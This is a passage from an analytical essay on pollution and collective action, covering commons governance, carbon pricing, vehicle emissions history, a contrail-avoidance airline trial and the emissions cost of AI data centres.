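The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, solved a harder problem. By the early 1970s about 100 of them were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. They listed the spots and drew lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They needed few inspectors, because a fisher who found someone else in a good spot when it was his turn would complain at once. They took more than ten years to work out the system by trial and error.

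Ostrom's cases are strong evidence against the idea that people who share a resource must ruin it. She also described failures, including other fisheries in Turkey, so her work doesn't show that people usually succeed. The successful communities tended to have clear boundaries, rules that users helped make, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. The atmosphere, by contrast, has billions of users and no boundary, and a coal plant's owner will never meet most of the people affected. Ostrom still argued that cities, regions and countries should act on climate change without waiting for a single global treaty, partly because many emissions cuts also bring local benefits such as cleaner air.

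### Carbon prices in 2026

Pigou's idea has spread, but slowly. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and emissions trading systems, seven more than a year earlier. In a trading system, a government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Together, the taxes and trading systems cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. According to S&P Global, the share rose from 24% in 2023 to 28% in 2024, mainly because China extended its trading system to more industries.

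The average carbon price is nearly $21 a tonne, about twice what it was in 2016, but about $6 when averaged over all emissions, including those with no price. In 2023 the EPA estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. Prices also vary a lot. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* gives an average of $68 for Europe and Central Asia, which collect more than 85% of the world's carbon pricing revenue.

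Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record 107bln in 2025* reports that new carbon trading systems or taxes have started in India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam. Revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20% in 2025, largely because Canada ended its federal charge on fuel that April.

The United States has retreated much further. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency argues in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to set such standards in response to global climate change. In September it also revoked the limits for power plants. According to Gross's *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial* (2026), the agency argued that greenhouse gases from these plants do not contribute to dangerous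 air pollution.

According to the American Public Power Association, the EPA also justified the vehicle repeal by finding that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on climate change. Any of the 100 countries in the example could say something similar about its own pollution, which is only 1% of the total. If they all refuse to cut their pollution for that reason, each loses the 150 it would have gained from cutting together.

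But free-riding on other countries does not fully explain the American repeals. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, an analysis by the economic research institute Resources for the Future, puts the lost health and climate benefits at more than five times the savings. For the power plant standards, the lost health benefits alone are more than double the EPA's claimed savings. Most of the extra illness and early death would be in the American Midwest and East. If these estimates are right, Americans as a whole would be better off with the power plant standards, even without counting the climate benefits. As in the factory town, however, the people who save money are not always the ones who breathe the fumes.

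### Whether better institutions only need better knowledge

Deutsch and his followers see failing institutions as one more problem that people don't yet know how to solve. We can partly test this claim. If ignorance is the main obstacle, people who know how to run a working rule should usually keep it, and rules should be missing mostly where nobody knows how to design them.

In some cases, people already wanted a solution and had to learn what worked. The fishers of Alanya wanted a fair system for years before they found one. When the European Union started trading carbon permits in 2005, governments gave out more than companies needed, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero. The EU later created a reserve that takes surplus permits off the market, and prices are now among the highest in the world.

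Canada fits less well. Its officials knew how to run a fuel charge, and they returned most of the money to households as rebates. A 2022 study by Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found that many Canadians underestimated their rebates, but telling them the true amount did not increase support for the policy and may have reduced it among Conservative voters. American officials also knew how to limit emissions from cars and power plants when the EPA abandoned its standards.

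A defender of the claim can answer that the Canadian government didn't know how to design a charge that voters would keep. This is partly right, because some rules create their own supporters. Catalytic converters gave carmakers a reason to want unleaded petrol. The European Union has adopted a carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, reduced by any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Exporting countries therefore have a reason to charge for carbon themselves and keep the money. In the example with 100 countries, members of an agreement could impose trade penalties worth more than 48 on any country that refused to join, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members for a similar reason. But trade penalties also cost the countries that impose them, so each country would prefer that the others impose them.

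People who oppose a rule can also learn, and they often have more reason to. In the factory town, venting is worth $99,700 a year to the owner, while clean air is worth $300 to each household. If a good lawyer costs $20,000, the owner will hire one, but no household will hire one alone. AI could narrow this gap by making expert advice cheap. If advice costs $20, it is worth buying when it raises a household's chance of getting clean air by at least about seven percentage points. A single household rarely has that much influence unless it uses the advice to organise the others.

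## Fuel-burning transport as a test case

The car began as a cleaner replacement for the horse. Catalytic converters later removed most of the poisons from its exhaust, and a fully electric car has no exhaust. An optimist can fairly describe this history as a series of inventions, each repairing damage from the one before. But some of these inventions would have come much later, or gone unused, if prices and laws hadn't also changed.

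### Horses and manure

According to a popular story, The Times of London predicted in 1894 that nine feet of manure would bury every street in the city within 50 years. Four years later, planners from around the world met in New York to discuss the problem and went home early because they had no answer. The problem disappeared after the car arrived.

Much of this story has no evidence. The prediction spread from Stephen Davies's FEE article *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), but nobody has found the prediction in The Times, which rejected the attribution in 2018. Access, a transport magazine, presents the 1898 conference as fact, but no record shows that it ended in failure. 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple* also told the story, until its editors learned that some details were unsubstantiated.

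The manure problem itself was real. The historian Joel Tarr reported in *Urban Pollution*, a 1971 American Heritage article, that an average city horse produced about 22 pounds of manure a day. Milwaukee's 12,500 horses left 133 tons a day in 1907, or about three-quarters of a pound for each resident. Health officials in Rochester, New York, calculated in 1900 that a year's manure from the city's horses would cover an acre 175 feet deep and breed sixteen billion flies. Flies carried typhoid, and people who worked in stables or lived near them caught more infectious diseases than the general public. New York City also had to remove 15,000 dead horses from its streets in 1880.

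For a time, the market for manure helped keep the streets clean. In 1803 New York spent about $26,000 on street cleaning and earned more than $29,000 by selling the manure as fertiliser. But as the number of horses grew, the supply of manure grew too, and people had less reason to collect it. The manure also became mixed with other litter, which made it harder to sell. The price mechanism that Julian Simon relied on works for scarce metals, but it failed here because manure was too plentiful.

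Electric streetcars replaced large numbers of horses before private cars did. Streetcar companies adopted electricity quickly from the late 1880s, and in 1892 the US Commissioner of Labor wrote that it was cheaper than horses and healthier for the city. Horse feed and land for stables were becoming more expensive. One writer estimated that a good motor truck did two and a half times as much work as a horse while causing a quarter of the congestion. No city banned horses completely. Owners mostly gave them up to save money, which also gave their neighbours cleaner streets for free.

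Governments also did a lot of the cleaning. In the 1890s New York hired the engineer George Waring, who sent out crews to collect manure and dead horses and pushed for laws against leaving horses in the street overnight. Historians interviewed for Nautilus' *Did Cars Save Our Cities From Horses?* (2013) argue that manure was a fairly small part of a larger waste problem, which cities reduced with sewers and sanitation laws. They also point out that private cars came to dominate American cities only after governments spent heavily on roads and required businesses to provide parking.

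Cars did help at first. Streets became cleaner, there were fewer flies, and goods were cheaper to deliver. But the car's supporters did not expect it to cause new problems. Scientific American described motor vehicles as "always noiseless or nearly so" and expected public health to improve enormously once horses were gone. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1920, and it now has more than 280 million motor vehicles.

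Manure was also easier to get rid of than carbon dioxide. Once the horses had gone, street sweepers and rain could clear what was left within weeks, but much of the carbon dioxide from a century of driving is still in the air.

### Smog and the catalytic converter

Los Angeles had its first severe smog in 1943. By the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit had traced much of the city's smog to car exhaust, but carmakers were slow to respond. In 1953 Ford told a Los Angeles County official that exhaust gases dispersed quickly and did not cause an air pollution problem. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting to a conspiracy.

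Drivers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, since other people would get nearly all the benefit. A clever California law of 1960 gave companies a reason to develop exhaust controls, which would become compulsory about a year after the state had approved two working devices. Carmakers said they could not have their own ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices, all from independent companies that hoped to sell them, and the carmakers then fitted their own controls to the 1966 models.

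Carmakers did not yet know how to make the 90% cuts that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required. They won several delays, but from 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. In the modern version, exhaust flows through a honeycomb coated with platinum, palladium and rhodium. These metals help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water, and nitrogen oxides into nitrogen. The converter works well only if the engine mixes air and fuel in almost exactly the right proportions, so engineers also had to develop oxygen sensors and electronic controls. The EPA estimates that new cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did.

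This is the strongest evidence in the history of the car for the repair claim. The solution took great ingenuity, but lawmakers created the demand for it before it was ready. They also ensured a very high take rate (the share of cases in which people choose an available solution), because carmakers could not legally sell new cars that failed the standard.

However, the converter slightly increases carbon dioxide emissions because it turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide. The 1970 standards did not limit carbon dioxide, so carmakers had no reason to look for a way to reduce it.

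Engineers can also use their skill to defeat a standard. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and turn the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

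### Electric cars

Around 1900, roughly a third of the cars on American roads were electric. They lost to petrol cars partly because their batteries were heavy and petrol became cheap. Charles Kettering, who later promoted leaded petrol, invented an electric starter that spared drivers of petrol cars from cranking the engine by hand.

Electric cars became practical again after companies began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 and learned to make them cheaply. The price per unit of energy stored in a battery pack has fallen by about 90% since 2010. Governments helped by subsidising electric cars while they were still expensive, which gave manufacturers enough sales to build large factories and improve their methods.

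People bought 1.85 million electric vehicles in July 2026, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global EV sales reach 1.85 million units in July 2026* (2026). Sales for the first seven months of the year totalled 11.5 million. Growth has slowed from 21% in the first eleven months of 2025, a figure from the firm's *Global EV sales reach 18.5 million units* (2025). These totals include plug-in hybrids, which can also burn petrol. Fully electric models made up 17.2% of cars sold worldwide in October 2025 (Leggett, 2025).

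Electric vehicle sales have risen in some regions and fallen in others. In *Global EV sales reached 1.75 million units in March 2026* (2026), Benchmark Mineral Intelligence reported that sales in the first quarter of 2026 were up 27% from a year earlier in Europe and down 27% in North America. They fell by 21% in China, which began charging half its usual purchase tax on electric cars in January, and rose by 79% in the rest of the world. In *Global EV sales reach 2.0 million units in June 2026* (2026), the firm attributes Europe's growth to laws, subsidies and high fuel prices. Changes in battery quality do not explain why sales rose there and fell in North America.

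The expiry of the $7,500 US tax credit for electric cars at the end of September 2025 was close to an experiment. Buyers rushed to claim the credit, which helped make that September a record month for electric car sales worldwide, according to *Record monthly EV sales, breaking the two million mark* (2025). North American sales in October were down 41% (Republic World, 2025), although the cars were the same. Some people who would have bought in October had bought a month or two early, but that can't easily explain why sales were still down by more than a quarter the following spring.

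Strong, lasting incentives can shift buyers to electric cars. Norway taxed petrol cars heavily and electric cars lightly for many years, and in 2024 nearly nine in ten new cars sold there were fully electric.

Even then, the cars on the road are replaced slowly. Suppose cars last 15 years and their total number stays the same. If every new car were electric from today, a third of all cars would be electric after five years. If 17% of new cars were electric, less than 6% of all cars would be electric by then. The International Energy Agency estimated that about 4% of the world's cars were electric at the end of 2024.

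Electric cars also cause emissions. Suppose making one emits four tonnes more carbon dioxide than making a petrol car, mainly because of the battery, and the petrol car then emits two tonnes a year. If charging the electric car from a fairly clean grid emits 0.7 tonnes a year, its total emissions fall below the petrol car's after about three years. If the power comes mostly from coal and charging emits 1.8 tonnes a year, that takes 20 years, which is longer than the car lasts. Europe's grid is clean enough for electric cars to reduce emissions substantially. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2025 that an average electric car sold in the European Union causes 73% less greenhouse gas over its lifetime than a petrol car.

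Total emissions from transport have nevertheless kept growing. The International Energy Agency put them at nearly 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022, 3% more than the year before, and they rose again in 2023 as air travel recovered from the pandemic. From 1990 to 2022 they grew by about 1.7% a year on average, or more than 70% in total. The figures include lorries, ships and planes, which are harder to run on batteries than cars are.

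### The rebound effect

Even as vehicles improve, total emissions can keep growing because people travel more. Some of that extra travel results from the improvement. Greater efficiency makes a service cheaper, so people use more of it and part of the expected saving is lost. That lost part is called the rebound effect.

The British economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in *The Coal Question* (1865). Many people hoped that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal last longer, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas". He argued that efficiency makes coal more profitable to use, so people build more engines and find new uses for them. Between 1830 and 1863, Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold, so they must have been making about thirty times as much iron.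 Efficiency was not the only cause, because railways were buying huge amounts of iron in those years.

How much of a saving survives depends on how strongly people respond to cost. Suppose engineers halve the fuel a car uses per kilometre, which also halves the fuel cost of each kilometre. Economists measure the response with an elasticity. If it is −0.2, a 1% fall in cost increases the distance people drive by about 0.2%. For a larger change, the calculation is:

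new distance ÷ old distance = (new cost per km ÷ old cost per km)^(−0.2) = 0.5^(−0.2) ≈ 1.15

People drive about 15% farther and use half as much fuel per kilometre, so they use 0.5 × 1.15, or about 57.5%, of the fuel they used before. Fuel use falls by about 42.5% instead of 50%. The extra driving cancels about 7.5 of the expected 50 percentage points, so the rebound is about 15%.

If the elasticity were −1, people would drive twice as far and save no fuel. If it were −1.5, they would drive 2.8 times as far and burn about 41% more fuel than before, which is the outcome Jevons feared.

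The rebound in driving is usually far below that point. The economists Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender studied American states from 1966 to 2001 and estimated a rebound of 4.5% in the short run and 22% in the long run. By the last five years of that period, the long-run figure had fallen to about 11%, because people had become richer and cared less about the cost of fuel. A 2018 review of 74 studies by Alexandros Dimitropoulos and colleagues found an average of 10% to 12% in the short run and 26% to 29% in the long run. Manuel Frondel and colleagues estimated an unusually high rebound of 57% to 67% for German households, but even at that level a third or more of the saving remains.

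The rebound can also depend on what kind of efficient car people buy. In 2009 the US government paid people to replace old cars with more efficient ones. Jeremy West and colleagues found that the buyers drove no more than similar people who had narrowly missed qualifying, apparently because the efficient cars were also smaller and less powerful.

Carmakers have lost a larger share of the possible fuel saving by making cars heavier and more powerful. The economist Christopher Knittel calculated that American cars could have gone nearly 60% farther on a gallon in 2006 than in 1980 if their weight and power had stayed the same. The actual improvement was about 15%, because most of the engineering progress went into weight and power instead. This is what we would expect if intelligence serves whatever goals people have, since buyers wanted speed and space more than they wanted to save fuel, and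 engineers supplied them.

A government can prevent the rebound from cheaper driving by raising fuel taxes. In the example, a tax that doubled the price of fuel would keep the cost of each kilometre the same, so people would have no reason to drive farther and fuel use would fall by the full 50%. But drivers would save no money, which may be why few politicians propose it. The rebound matters less for the climate with an electric car on a clean grid, since an extra kilometre emits very little, though the extra driving still adds to traffic and tyre dust.

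Aviation emissions roughly doubled between 1990 and 2019. Planes became more than twice as energy efficient, but people and freight flew about four times as far in total. The rebound from cheaper flights accounts for some of the growth in flying, but much of it came from rising incomes.

### Steering planes around contrails

Planes also warm the climate by leaving contrails, which airlines could reduce without new engines or fuel. These white streaks form when water vapour condenses on engine soot in cold, humid air and freezes. Most disappear quickly, but some spread into thin clouds that trap heat for hours. Google estimates that contrails account for roughly a third of aviation's total effect on the climate (Armada and Vogler, 2026, *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*).

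A small share of flights causes most contrail warming, and a plane can often avoid the humid air where these contrails form by flying a few thousand feet higher or lower. *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance* (Dean, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated flights that did this caused 80% to 90% less contrail warming and burned less than 0.4% more fuel. It cites estimates that avoidance costs less than €1 to €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with €14 to €61 for reducing contrails with cleaner fuel.

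American Airlines and Google tested the idea on scheduled flights (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*). The trial ran for 17 weeks from 15 January 2025 on 28 routes from the United States to Europe, although the researchers left the first week out of their analysis. Planes on these routes mostly fly at night, when contrails almost always warm the Earth. During the day, contrails also reflect sunlight, so some cool it.

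Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each pair of cities to the treatment group or the control group. An AI system trained on satellite images used the weather forecast to predict where contrails would form. The researchers counted a flight only if the airline's ordinary flight plan would cause contrail warming equivalent to at least 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This left 1,172 flights in the control group and 1,232 in the treatment group.

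For flights in the treatment group, planning software from the company Flightkeys produced an extra plan that avoided contrails. The software priced contrail warming at $50 per tonne, which nobody paid, and weighed it against fuel, delays and other costs. Taking part was voluntary, and dispatchers, the airline employees who plan flights and share responsibility for them with the pilots, could choose the new plan or an ordinary one.

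After the trial ended, another automated system matched contrails in satellite images to the planes that had made them. Planes in the control group left visible contrails along 5.9% of the distance they flew within the satellite's view. The 112 flights that followed a contrail-avoiding plan as intended left them along 2.1%. After adjusting for differences in aircraft type, Sankar and colleagues calculated a reduction of 62.0% (95% confidence interval 47.1% to 75.3%).

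Across all 1,232 flights in the treatment group, the reduction was only 11.6%, because dispatchers released the new plan to the pilots of 190 flights (15.4%). Sankar and colleagues report that 7.8% of flights both received and followed the plan, but 112 out of 1,232 is 9.1%.

Flights that used the new plans burned about as much fuel as those in the control group. Simulations suggest that avoidance would add 0.1% to 0.2% to an airline's total fuel use, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size.

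### How much the trial proves

The 62.0% figure may be too high because dispatchers chose which flights would use the new plan. They told the researchers that they were less likely to use it when they were busy, and they tend to be busy in bad weather, which may also affect contrails. The software may also have had more trouble finding a practical route around large areas of humid air. The 112 flights could therefore have been ones that would have made fewer contrails anyway.

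To check this, the researchers compared each flight with an ordinary plan that the software had produced for the same flight. They could not observe contrails from a plan that nobody flew, so they used the AI forecast to estimate them. This method gave a smaller reduction of 49.2%, with an interval from 34.9% to 60.9%.

The 11.6% figure probably also overstates the effect of the new plans. If the 190 flights with released plans made 29.5% fewer contrails, as the researchers estimate, and the other 1,042 made as many as the control group, the total reduction would have been about 4.5%. The other 1,042 must also have made fewer contrails than the control group, perhaps because they had different weather or routes. The interval for the 11.6% figure runs from 2.1% to 20.3%, which includes 4.5%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats flights as independent, although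 planes on the same route in the same week often meet similar weather.

Two referees raised other doubts in the public review of *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026). One accepted the reduction in contrails but not the estimated 69.3% reduction in warming on the 112 flights, because the researchers had used average warming for the place, season and time of day instead of the weather on the day. The researchers replied that they had counted warming only where the satellite detected a contrail, and they added an estimate of 83.0% based on weather forecasts for each flight. The other referee wanted them to emphasise how wide the interval around 11.6% was, and they agreed.

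Scientists also disagree about how much contrails warm the climate. *Google's AI cut contrails 62% on American Airlines flights* (Buntz, 2026) describes research by Andreas Petzold and colleagues, who found that more than 80% of long-lived contrails form inside existing clouds, where they may cause less warming. If contrails cause much less warming than Google thinks, burning extra fuel to avoid them is harder to justify, because the carbon dioxide from that fuel stays in the air for centuries.

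### Why dispatchers kept the usual plan

In interviews after the trial, dispatchers gave reasons that had little to do with the quality of the forecast. Some of the new plans required planes to climb or descend mid-flight, which is safe but which dispatchers and crews preferred to avoid. American Airlines also likes its planes to follow an organised system of tracks across the North Atlantic, and the software feature that makes this easy did not work with the new plans. The screen showed areas to avoid from above but not from the side, so dispatchers often couldn't see why the software recommended a change in altitude.

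Dispatchers put safety first, efficiency second and contrails third. They sometimes rejected a plan because of turbulence, and they had less time to consider a second plan when they were busy. Some dispatchers released the new plans much more often than others. Pilots followed the released plans closely enough only 112 times out of 190. They had no contrail forecast in the cockpit to show them why a plan contained an unusual change of altitude.

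Better software could remove several of these obstacles, so an optimist can fairly say that more ingenuity would solve them. The airline's lack of a financial incentive would be harder to fix. It pays for fuel and delays but not for contrails, and avoiding contrails is extra work for its dispatchers. When the results came out in March 2026, American Airlines said it was not yet making contrail avoidance a routine part of flight planning, according to Newsday. Thomas Walker of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, said other major airlines had shown "a little bit of pushback".

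Cathay Pacific, an airline based in Hong Kong, has tried sending the forecasts to the pilots. Its trial with Google began in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Cathay Pacific, Google expand AI trials to cut climate-warming aircraft contrails* (2026). Pilots received them over the plane's Wi-Fi, in the same electronic folder as their other flight information. Armada and Vogler, who work at Google, report that the airline targeted more than 100 flights and that more than 80 followed a contrail-avoiding route. Google estimates from satellite images that this cut their contrail warming by roughly 40%, and that more than half of the total saving came from the route between Hong Kong and Singapore.

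The take rate of around 80% is far higher than in the American trial, which suggests that crews will follow these plans when an airline organises the work. But Cathay Pacific had picked the flights for the purpose, while the American dispatchers were handling their normal workload. Armada and Vogler also mention no control group, so the 40% is weaker evidence than the American results. In September 2026 the two companies announced a larger second phase.

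### From a solution to less harm

More intelligence would help airlines find better routes, but the American trial shows that this achieves little when few flights use them. If perfect forecasts had allowed the same 112 flights to avoid every contrail, total contrails across all 1,232 flights would have fallen by about 9%. If half of the flights had followed the existing plans and each had cut its contrails by the more cautious estimate of 49.2%, the total would have fallen by about 25%. Until many more flights use the plans, the airline would gain more from persuading its dispatchers than from improving its forecasts.

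A charge on contrails could give airlines a reason to avoid them. At $50 a tonne, an airline would owe at least $500 for each eligible flight that followed its ordinary plan. If avoidance costs less than €3 a tonne, avoiding 10 tonnes of warming would cost the airline less than €30. AI has made such a charge easier to enforce, since satellites can already match many contrails to particular planes, but governments would still have to impose it.

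Streetcar companies switched from horses to electricity without such a charge because electricity was cheaper, whereas catalytic converters spread only because of the law. Falling battery prices are bringing electric cars closer to being cheaper than fuel-burning ones.

Total harm then falls only if the improvement outweighs the growth in travel. If cars emit 99% less of a pollutant per kilometre and people drive twice as far, total emissions still fall by 98%. But if cars go 15% farther on a litre of fuel, 15% more driving cancels the saving. Carbon dioxide from transport has followed the second pattern so far. Electric cars on a clean grid could change that for road travel, but most cars bought in 2025 still burn petrol or diesel, and many will be on the road until about 2040.

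## Whether artificial intelligence repays its own environmental cost

AI companies' data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, will use more fuel now, but the AI is supposed to help people use much less later. Similarly, but on a much smaller scale, an electric car takes years to make up for the emissions from making its battery. Altman and Ng both expect AI to help with the climate, but two other technology leaders have said more about the environmental harm.

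### Two bets on AI

In October 2024 an interviewer at an American think tank asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet its climate goals as well as AI's energy needs. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, Schmidt said the world would miss the goals regardless because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". He expected better batteries and power lines to save some energy, but thought AI's needs would far exceed those savings.

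Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in September 2026 that in four or five years "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel". He also said the world had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy, and that people who want to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI". As Jacobin points out, he did not commit to a particular solution. He thought it could be solar, fission, fusion or hydroelectric power.

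Both men would profit from spending on AI even if the cuts in emissions never came, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. Nvidia sells the chips that fill data centres. Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI, according to the scientist and author Gary Marcus in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*.

Schmidt's best argument is that limiting AI would achieve little. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that electricity for data centres caused 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). That was about 0.4% of the world's 41.6 billion tonnes. If AI helped people cut all other emissions by half a percent, the reduction would be larger than data centres' emissions.

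Huang's optimism about clean power also has some support. Slides from the IEA (2025) show that technology companies are the largest corporate buyers of renewable power through long-term contracts and have signed contracts for small nuclear reactors. Gordon also concedes in Jacobin that nobody can fully describe a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### What data centres emit

American companies rarely publish how much power each of their data centres uses. Dominici (2026) explains in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* that researchers at Harvard therefore had to start by finding the buildings. They listed 403 of the country's largest data centres and checked each one against satellite images. Their study, published in Nature Sustainability in November 2026, covers May 2024 to April 2025.

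An earlier draft, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, gives more detail on the method. The average centre could draw up to 39.9 megawatts. The researchers could not see how hard each one was working, so they tried several assumptions, and their central one was 58% of capacity. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the electricity used was:

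403 × 39.9 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 terawatt-hours

This is about 1.8% of all the electricity used in the United States. The other assumptions gave totals between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours.

To estimate emissions, the researchers assumed that each data centre used the average mix of power in its region, so a coal plant that generated 10% of a region's electricity would supply 10% of the power for the data centres there. They estimated emissions of 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a range of 21 to 31 million, which is about as much as Denmark emits. Fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the electricity. Emissions varied greatly by location, and a unit of electricity in Wyoming produced more than twice as much carbon as one in Oregon.

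These figures come from a model, not from measurements at the sites. In the June 2026 draft, the researchers calculated 37 to 54 million tonnes from the same amount of electricity, so the carbon estimate is probably less certain than its published range suggests. The draft also estimates that the 403 centres account for 56% to 82% of the electricity used by American data centres of this type. EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) reports that the researchers could not separate AI from other computing, so the total includes other work too.

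The method also divides up pollution that power plants already cause. It doesn't measure how much more they will emit when someone builds another data centre. If a gas plant supplies the extra power, the added emissions per unit of electricity could be well above the regional average. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) estimates that without stronger clean energy policies, data centres' demand for fossil power would raise annual carbon dioxide emissions from American power plants by 19% to 29%.

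Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use 950 in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). The energy needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unmatched in the history of energy, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. But more people are using AI, and for more demanding work, so total energy use keeps growing, much as coal use did in the case Jevons described.

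Forecasts of the resulting emissions differ more than forecasts of electricity use. *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026) reports that researchers at the United Nations University expect 935 terawatt-hours of electricity use and 399 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2030. In 2025 the IEA projected only 300 million tonnes by 2035. Since the two groups expect nearly the same electricity use in 2030, they probably disagree mainly about how clean the power will be.

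Google's and Microsoft's own reports show the same trend. According to Project Syndicate, by early 2025 Google's emissions had risen 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's 29% since 2020, largely because of data centres. Both companies also advertise their use of AI for sustainability.

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that power for American data centres does about $25 billion of damage through air pollution and greenhouse gases, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. He finds this small compared with the possible productivity gains from AI. But as in the earlier example of the factory owner, the people who gain are often not the ones who breathe the pollution. Higher productivity also doesn't remove any carbon dioxide.

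### Where the savings would come from

The most detailed estimate of how much AI could reduce emissions comes from *Green and intelligent* by Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025). They studied electricity, meat and dairy, and cars, which together cause nearly half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. They calculated that AI could reduce annual emissions in 2035 by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with what they would otherwise be.

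The researchers started from the S-shaped curve that sales of new products tend to follow over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as the market fills up. They rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each clean product is, using a five-point scale from dark red to dark green, and matched each combination of ratings to a point on the curve. They then asked how much AI could improve the ratings by 2035. If AI made a product cheaper, for example, the product would move further along the curve and more people would buy it.

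Electricity accounts for 1.8 billion tonnes of the saving in both the low and the high estimate. Wind and solar farms produce much less than their maximum output, partly because grid operators can't always use the power when it is available. Stern and colleagues assume that better forecasts and grid management could raise the farms' useful output by up to 20%. They don't expect AI to lead to many more wind and solar farms, which are already cheap and attractive.

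In meat and dairy, the saving depends on people changing what they eat. Without AI's help, the researchers expect alternative proteins to take 8% to 14% of the market by 2035. If AI finds proteins with better taste and texture, they expect 18% to 33%, which would save 0.9 to 1.6 billion tonnes. If AI also makes these foods as cheap as meat and milk, they expect 27% to 50%, which would save 1.7 to 3.0 billion tonnes.

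Cars contribute the remaining 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes. Most of this comes from people sharing cars and so driving fewer kilometres in total. The rest comes from cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers, which the researchers think could raise the share of people choosing electric cars by 25 to 28 percentage points.

Stern and colleagues compare these savings with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions from data centres in 2035, and conclude that AI would prevent more emissions than it causes. They count the emissions from all of AI's uses but the savings from only three sectors, which biases the comparison against AI. But they also leave out effects that could make AI look much worse, including the rebound effect and any help AI gives to polluting industries.

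Even the low end of their range, 3.2 billion tonnes, requires the full improvement in wind and solar output and roughly twice as many people choosing alternative proteins. The calculation shows how much AI could save if people adopted its solutions on that scale, but readers can easily mistake it for a prediction. Borenstein and McDermott (2026), in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, quote former US vice president Al Gore as saying that Stern predicted a 6% to 9% cut by 2030, although the figures in Stern's article are for 2035.

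Outsiders also can't fully check the work, because Systemiq, the consultancy where most of the researchers work, holds the underlying data and has not made them public. Stern had promoted the same idea in a guest post on Google's website (Stern (2024), in *Green and intelligent*), though he is more independent than Microsoft and Google, which produced two earlier estimates with consulting firms.

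### Which kind of AI

Ketan Joshi, an energy analyst who has worked for renewable energy companies, collected the most prominent claims that AI will help the climate and checked what evidence they cited. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a report for environmental groups, he found that only 26% of them cited published academic research and 36% cited nothing. The rest relied on weaker sources such as company websites.

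A poorly supported claim may still be true, and the 26% might include the largest savings. Joshi's second finding is more damaging to the bet. Most of the claims were about older, narrower kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. These use far less energy than the generative systems that write text or make videos, and they are not the reason companies are building so many data centres. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot or similar tool had produced a large, verified cut in emissions.

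If he is right, people could have many of the savings without most of the new data centres. A fair test of Schmidt's bet would then count only the savings the world would lose by building fewer data centres. A better forecast for a wind farm wouldn't count if a small model could produce it.

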